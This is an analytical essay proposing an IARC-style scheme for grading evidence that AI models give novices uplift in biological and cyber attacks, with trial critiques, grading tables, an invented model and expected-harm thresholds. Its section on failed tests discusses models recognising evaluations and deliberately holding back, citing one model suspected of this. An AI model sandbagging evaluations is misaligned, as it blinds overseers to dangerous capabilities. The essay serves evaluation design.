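In an uplift trial, researchers randomly give some participants an AI model and let the others use only ordinary tools such as web search. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran such a trial with 153 people with little laboratory experience. About half could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. For eight weeks, all participants worked without guidance on laboratory tasks chosen to resemble the steps of making a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported that 5.2 per cent of the people with models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference of one person.

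The trial was too small, given the difficulty of the task, to show that the models were useless. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part. People with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis devised after the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chance of success.

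The choice of task matters as much as the number of people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on biology problems done at a computer. Novices were about four times as accurate with AI models as without them. Someone who relied on that study alone would greatly overestimate how much similar models helped people in Active Site's laboratory.

In a much larger trial led by Amazon, 527 non-experts wrote plans for hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). One group used only web search, another used an unreleased model from the start, and a third planned without the model and then revised with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced.

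The researchers fixed in advance what would count as material uplift. The improvement had to be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, equal at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appear both in plans written from scratch and in revisions. Only the radiological plans met all three criteria. Amazon then retrained the model and strengthened its filters, and in a repeat of the test the model no longer exceeded the limits.

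Correcting for multiple comparisons answers critics' complaint about IARC's reading of the glyphosate mouse studies. The trial is still weak because nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are expert opinions about whether the plans would work, and because a developer was testing its own model. A panel could accept the method and ask an independent team to repeat the final test.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains evidence that a panel should grade as inadequate. The company ran a small trial to see whether its Beam model helped novices more than another developer's model, Kimi K3. The trial involved no laboratory work, the difference was not statistically significant, and one participant's result was far from the rest. Reflection nevertheless concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift". A trial this weak cannot support a negative conclusion. Comparing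 two models also cannot show how much either one helps novices beyond what the internet already provides.

Researchers have begun to agree on what a good trial looks like. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines, which include keeping the same version of the model throughout a trial and checking whether the comparison group is secretly using AI. In Active Site's trial, 4 of the 76 people in that group admitted to occasional use, though leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. For a new claim that AI caused an effect, the guidelines also set the significance level at 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05.

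Real incidents can add to the results of the trials, but an incident alone would usually provide limited evidence, because investigators seldom know what an attacker would have managed without the model. The break-in at Hugging Face, in which AI agents acted without a human attacker, is better evidence of what models can do by themselves.

### Automated tests and component skills

The simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network is the best public example of an automated test of a whole task, but its results are imprecise because each model made only ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues calculate that GPT-5.5's 2 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate between about 3 and 56 per cent. The same method gives a range of about 26 to 88 per cent for Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of its 10 attempts.

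Anterola and colleagues propose that developers add safeguards once the lower end of this range is above zero. They intend this rule to prevent a single lucky attempt from triggering safeguards, but with their method, one success is enough to raise the lower end above zero. A panel should instead require the lower end to exceed a set rate, such as 10 per cent. Mythos Preview's result would meet that standard, but GPT-5.5's would not.

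The panel also has to fix the computing budget. Anterola and colleagues report that giving models ten times as much computing in this test improved their results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. A developer could therefore get a reassuring result by ending the test early.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist, developed with 23 experts, for reporting automated tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. Developers should state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were active, and how they tried to get the model's best performance. They should also report how many times they ran the test and how uncertain the result is. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer gives it to an independent body, which confirms this in the report. The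 checklist covers only the quality of the reporting, so a panel would still have to judge whether the test was well designed.

Component skills are the easiest to test, but the results are easy to overinterpret. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but a few months later Active Site found no clear benefit for novices in a laboratory. In Amazon's trial, experts rated 19 to 69 per cent of the model's instruction as expert-level, depending on the type of weapon, yet the model gave material uplift for only one type. Newer tests come closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks that require a model to interpret raw experimental data. Even a perfect score would not show whether an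 untrained person could follow the model's advice.

### The grades and the combination table

The grades follow IARC's closely.

| Grade | People using the model | Automated tests of the whole task | Component skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient ("strong" for component skills) | Two independent trials together show a rise in success of at least 10 percentage points, with a p-value below 0.005, and the panel can rule out bias and confounding | Two independent teams each find a success rate whose 95 per cent interval lies entirely above 10 per cent | The model matches specialists on all the main skills, in several independent tests |
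| Limited | Real help is credible, but the panel cannot rule out chance, bias or confounding | The model sometimes succeeds, but the result is imprecise or comes from only one team | The model matches specialists on some skills |
| Inadequate | Studies are missing or too weak for a conclusion | Tests are missing or too weak for a conclusion | Tests are missing or too weak for a conclusion |
| Suggesting lack of capability | Two trials, each large enough to detect a rise of 10 points, rule out a rise that large | Two teams that tried hard to make the model succeed find no successes | Not used |

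The 10-point and 10 per cent figures are judgements about how much help should count as dangerous. A hazard classification therefore includes a small value judgement, which the panel should make before it sees any results.

| People using the model | Automated tests | Component skills | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any grade | Any grade | Demonstrated |
| Limited | Sufficient | Any grade | Probable |
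| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong | Probable |
| Less than limited | Sufficient | Strong | Probable |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Less than strong | Possible |
| Less than limited | Sufficient | Less than strong | Possible |
| Less than limited | Less than sufficient | Strong | Possible |
| Suggesting lack | Suggesting lack | Less than strong | Not found |
| All other combinations | | | Not classifiable |

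"Less than limited" covers the two lowest grades. The scheme differs from IARC's in two ways. A panel can rate a model "Probable" without any evidence from people, because trials take months and the panel may need to act sooner. The scheme also separates "Not found" from "Not classifiable", so that a model that has passed thorough tests does not share a label with one that nobody has tested.

### Classifying an invented model

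Suppose a panel is assessing whether a hypothetical model called Alder can help people with basic computer training break into a small company's network.

In a trial of 200 people, half use Alder with its safeguards switched off and half use only the internet. On a simulated network, 22 of the 100 people with Alder succeed, compared with 10 of the 100 without it. The difference of 12 percentage points is above the minimum, but the p-value is about 0.02 and there is only one trial, so the panel grades the evidence from people as limited.

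Two independent teams then let Alder attack the simulated network alone. It succeeds in 9 of 20 attempts for one team and 8 of 20 for the other. The lower ends of the 95 per cent intervals are 23 and 19 per cent, so the panel grades the automated tests as sufficient. Alder matches specialists on some but not all of the skills involved, so the panel grades that evidence as limited. The table gives a verdict of "Probable".

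Suppose another team repeats the trial and gets the same numbers. With both trials combined, 44 of 200 people succeed with Alder and 20 of 200 without it. The size of the effect has not changed, but the p-value drops to about 0.001. The evidence from people becomes sufficient, and the verdict moves up to "Demonstrated".

If the second team had seen Alder succeed only once in 20 attempts, the evidence from the automated tests would be graded limited and the verdict would drop to "Possible". Changing the grade for component skills would make no difference, because the automated tests and the trial already support "Probable". To contest the verdict, the developer would do best to challenge one of those two.

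### From expected harm to a threshold

None of these verdicts indicates how capable a model may become before it needs stronger safeguards. To set that threshold, a panel would have to estimate the harm at several possible thresholds and then judge how much is tolerable, as ICRP did for radiation workers. Expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the harm per success.

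All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that novices make 10,000 attempts a year to break into small companies, that 2 per cent succeed, and that each success costs the victim $100,000. Without AI, the expected harm is

10,000 × 0.02 × $100,000 = $20 million a year

Suppose a regulator decides that society will tolerate up to $30 million a year of extra harm from AI. This is the main value judgement, and no trial can supply it. If the number of attempts and the cost of each success stay the same, the highest tolerable success rate P satisfies

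10,000 × P × $100,000 = $20 million + $30 million

and P is 5 per cent. The capability threshold is therefore the level of ability at which AI raises novices' success from 2 to 5 per cent, or by a factor of 2.5. The next table shows how the threshold changes if the regulator tolerates more or less harm, or if easier attacks tempt more people to try.

| Tolerable extra harm per year | Highest tolerable success rate, same number of attempts | Highest tolerable success rate, half as many attempts again |
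|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 3% | 2% |
| $30 million | 5% | 3.3% |
| $100 million | 12% | 8% |

In the top right cell, the threshold equals the success rate without AI. The extra attempts alone would use up the $10 million, so a model would be over the limit even if it made nobody more skilful.

In the first trial, Alder made success 2.2 times as likely. If the same factor applied to real attacks, 4.4 per cent would succeed, and Alder would add $24 million of harm a year, just within the limit of $30 million. If the number of attempts also rose by half, Alder would add $46 million, and safeguards would have to prevent just over a third of that to stay within the limit. The factor of 2.2 is itself uncertain because it comes from a single trial. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about 1.1 to 4.4, which puts the extra harm between about $2 million and nearly $70 million a year if the number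 of attempts stays the same.

The regulator would therefore have to make another value judgement, about whether to use the best estimate or a more cautious one. A regulator as cautious as ICRP would use a figure near the top of the range and treat Alder as over the threshold. Koessler and colleagues add that whoever chooses the tolerable level must decide how to weigh benefits against harms and how much the cost of safeguards should matter. If companies used Alder to find and repair weaknesses in their own networks, some of the harm this prevented could count in Alder's favour.

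The $30 million also has to cover all models on the market combined. If ten developers could each add that much, the total would be $300 million. ICRP's dose constraints deal with the same problem.

Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, which is a good argument for having a panel make the estimates. They also mention that Britain's nuclear regulator uses two levels. Risks above the upper level are unacceptable, and risks below the lower level, one in a million a year, are broadly acceptable. Two levels would suit AI better than one, because estimates are so uncertain that many models would fall near any single line. If a model's risk fell between the levels, its developer could continue but would have to reduce the risk as far as it reasonably could.

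### Why cyber misuse has a figure and biological weapons do not

Anterola and colleagues give an illustrative figure for cyber misuse of about $68 billion a year with open public access. It rises and falls with the estimate it is based on, that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year (90 per cent interval $100 billion to $1 trillion). About 73 per cent of the $68 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing, which defenders also use AI to counter. If those defences offset three-quarters of the amount from common crimes, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

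Despite these large uncertainties, every version of the figure is well above the $1 billion benchmark. The calculation can therefore support the conclusion that public access adds too much harm, though $68 billion is too uncertain to quote as a forecast. Anterola and colleagues base their proposed trigger on test results rather than the dollar figure. No model before 2026 had completed the simulated attack, and two then did.

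They offer no figure for biological weapons because they have no record of sophisticated modern attacks to base one on. They also found no test that covered every stage of an attack, was still hard enough to separate the best models, and had been checked by several organisations. Anthropic's uplift trials with experts came closest. Claude Opus 4 improved scores for written plans by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so all these differences could be due to chance.

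Forecasts can partly fill the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey, connected to Active Site's trial, in which forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This is one of the few published links between a trial result and actual harm. To calculate expected harm, a panel would also need to know how likely an outbreak is now and how many people it would kill.

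The need for an attacker to succeed at every stage is less reassuring than it seems. Anterola and colleagues take some comfort from it, because AI mainly helps with information and the physical stages remain hard. But the chances of getting through each stage multiply, so AI can raise the overall chance of success without making the physical stages any easier. Suppose someone has a 20 per cent chance of getting through the stages that need information and a 1 per cent chance of getting through the physical ones. The overall chance is 0.2 per cent. If AI raises the 20 per cent to 80, the overall chance is still only 0.8 per cent, but the expected harm has quadrupled. That increase would matter for an attack that could kill very large numbers of people.

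Evidence too thin for a numerical estimate can still support a grade. A panel could have classified the leading models of mid-2025 on whether they help novices with dangerous laboratory work. Active Site's trial made some benefit credible but could not rule out chance, so the evidence from people was limited. The evidence from automated tests was also limited, because no test covered the whole task and the models had excellent scores on some component skills but gave poor advice on others. The verdict would be "Possible". Someone who graded the trial as inadequate would get "Not classifiable", and the two sides could then argue about that specific trial, whereas people who disagreed about a casualty estimate would have no such shared evidence to argue about.

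### A chemical stays the same but a model changes

An AI model can gain new tools, lose its safeguards or be updated between studies, whereas atrazine is always the same molecule. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, show why this matters in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They examined the records of Active Site's trial, including one step that required only analysis at a computer. The original study counted 56 people who had models as having asked for the right materials. According to the laboratory notebooks, only 29 of them had, in their last attempt, used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Many people had failed before their practical skill mattered, often after bad advice from a model. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

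A panel can deal with much of this by classifying a specific configuration and stating the model version, tools, computing budget and safeguards in its verdict. The guidelines on trials likewise treat each result as information about one configuration rather than about AI in general. Chemistry has a milder version of the problem, since Roundup contains ingredients besides glyphosate.

A panel should treat safeguards as part of exposure. It should therefore grade the model with its safeguards off, as Active Site did, because the hazard remains if someone bypasses them. It can then account for the safeguards when it estimates risk, as a radiation inspector accounts for shielding.

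A panel need not repeat a trial of the same size for every new version of a model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly gave people either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a piece of software run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. A panel could use the same method to compare each new model with one it has already classified. It could also retest component skills. If 2026 models matched specialists on all the main laboratory skills, and the panel still accepted the 2025 trial as limited evidence, the verdict would move from "Possible" to "Probable" without another eight-week trial. These shortcuts carry forward any mistake in the original classification, so the panel should repeat the full trial from time to time.

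### When a model fails a test

A model may fail a capability test because it lacks the ability, because the testers used it badly, or because it recognised the test and behaved differently. A success is much easier to interpret, since a model without the ability cannot pass unless the test is faulty.

Testing a model too few times can miss a dangerous capability, just as a toxicology study with too few animals can miss a real effect. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, testers would need about 300 failures in a row. They would also have to show that they gave the model suitable tools and enough computing power. The scheme therefore makes "Not found" hard to reach, and a developer that tests carelessly gets "Not classifiable" instead.

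A model may behave differently when it is being tested, a problem with no parallel in animal cancer studies because a rat does not know that it is in an experiment. Anterola and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.6 may have seemed less helpful than its predecessor because it recognised that it was in a trial. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) distinguishes tests of what a model can do from "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely it is to behave in a certain way. A panel would need both kinds to interpret a low score. Testers could disguise the test as ordinary work, compare the results with records of real use, and briefly train the model on the task. A large jump in its score after very little training would suggest that the model already had the ability.

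These checks would catch some models that hold back but could not prove that a model isn't holding back. The scheme can only keep that uncertainty from counting as evidence of safety, by letting positive results raise a verdict much more easily than negative results can lower it. This will sometimes place unnecessary restrictions on a harmless model.

### Labels that hide the size of the effect

IARC puts both processed meat and tobacco smoking in Group 1, although smoking is much more dangerous. An AI scheme would also put unequal risks in the same category. A model that raised novices' success from 10 to 22 per cent and one that raised it from 10 to 90 per cent could both be "Demonstrated", and a newspaper would probably report them as equally dangerous.

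The panel can reduce the problem by publishing the size of the effect next to the verdict. Alder's entry after the second trial could read "Demonstrated: novices, safeguards off, success rises from 10 to 22 per cent". *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish scores for people alone, for the AI alone and for both together, with confidence intervals, and a panel could do the same. Readers should still not rank models by figures from different kinds of study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against this because some studies score written answers and others observe people in a laboratory.

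IARC's evidence often comes from rats given very large doses. AI panels have an easier task in this respect, because an uplift trial measures a model's effect on people directly and gives them about as much access to the model as a real user would have. But the trial uses a harmless task in place of a real attack, and adding participants does not show how well the results would carry over.

### Sudden jumps in ability

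ICRP can estimate risk at low doses because it assumes that risk rises in a straight line. An AI panel should not make the same assumption about capability. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get every one right. The chance of finishing depends on how reliable the model is at each step:

| Reliability at each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

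As the reliability of each step rises from 80 to 95 per cent, the chance of completing the whole task becomes more than five times as high. A developer that tests only the whole task may see little progress for several versions and then a sudden leap, as happened with the simulated network attack. Testing component skills gives earlier warning, because testers can see each step become more reliable before the model can complete the task.

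This is a reason to set the threshold well below the ability that would cause intolerable harm. How far below depends on how long the safeguards take to build and how quickly models are improving. If a developer needs six months to build them, the threshold should be at least six months of expected progress below the dangerous level.
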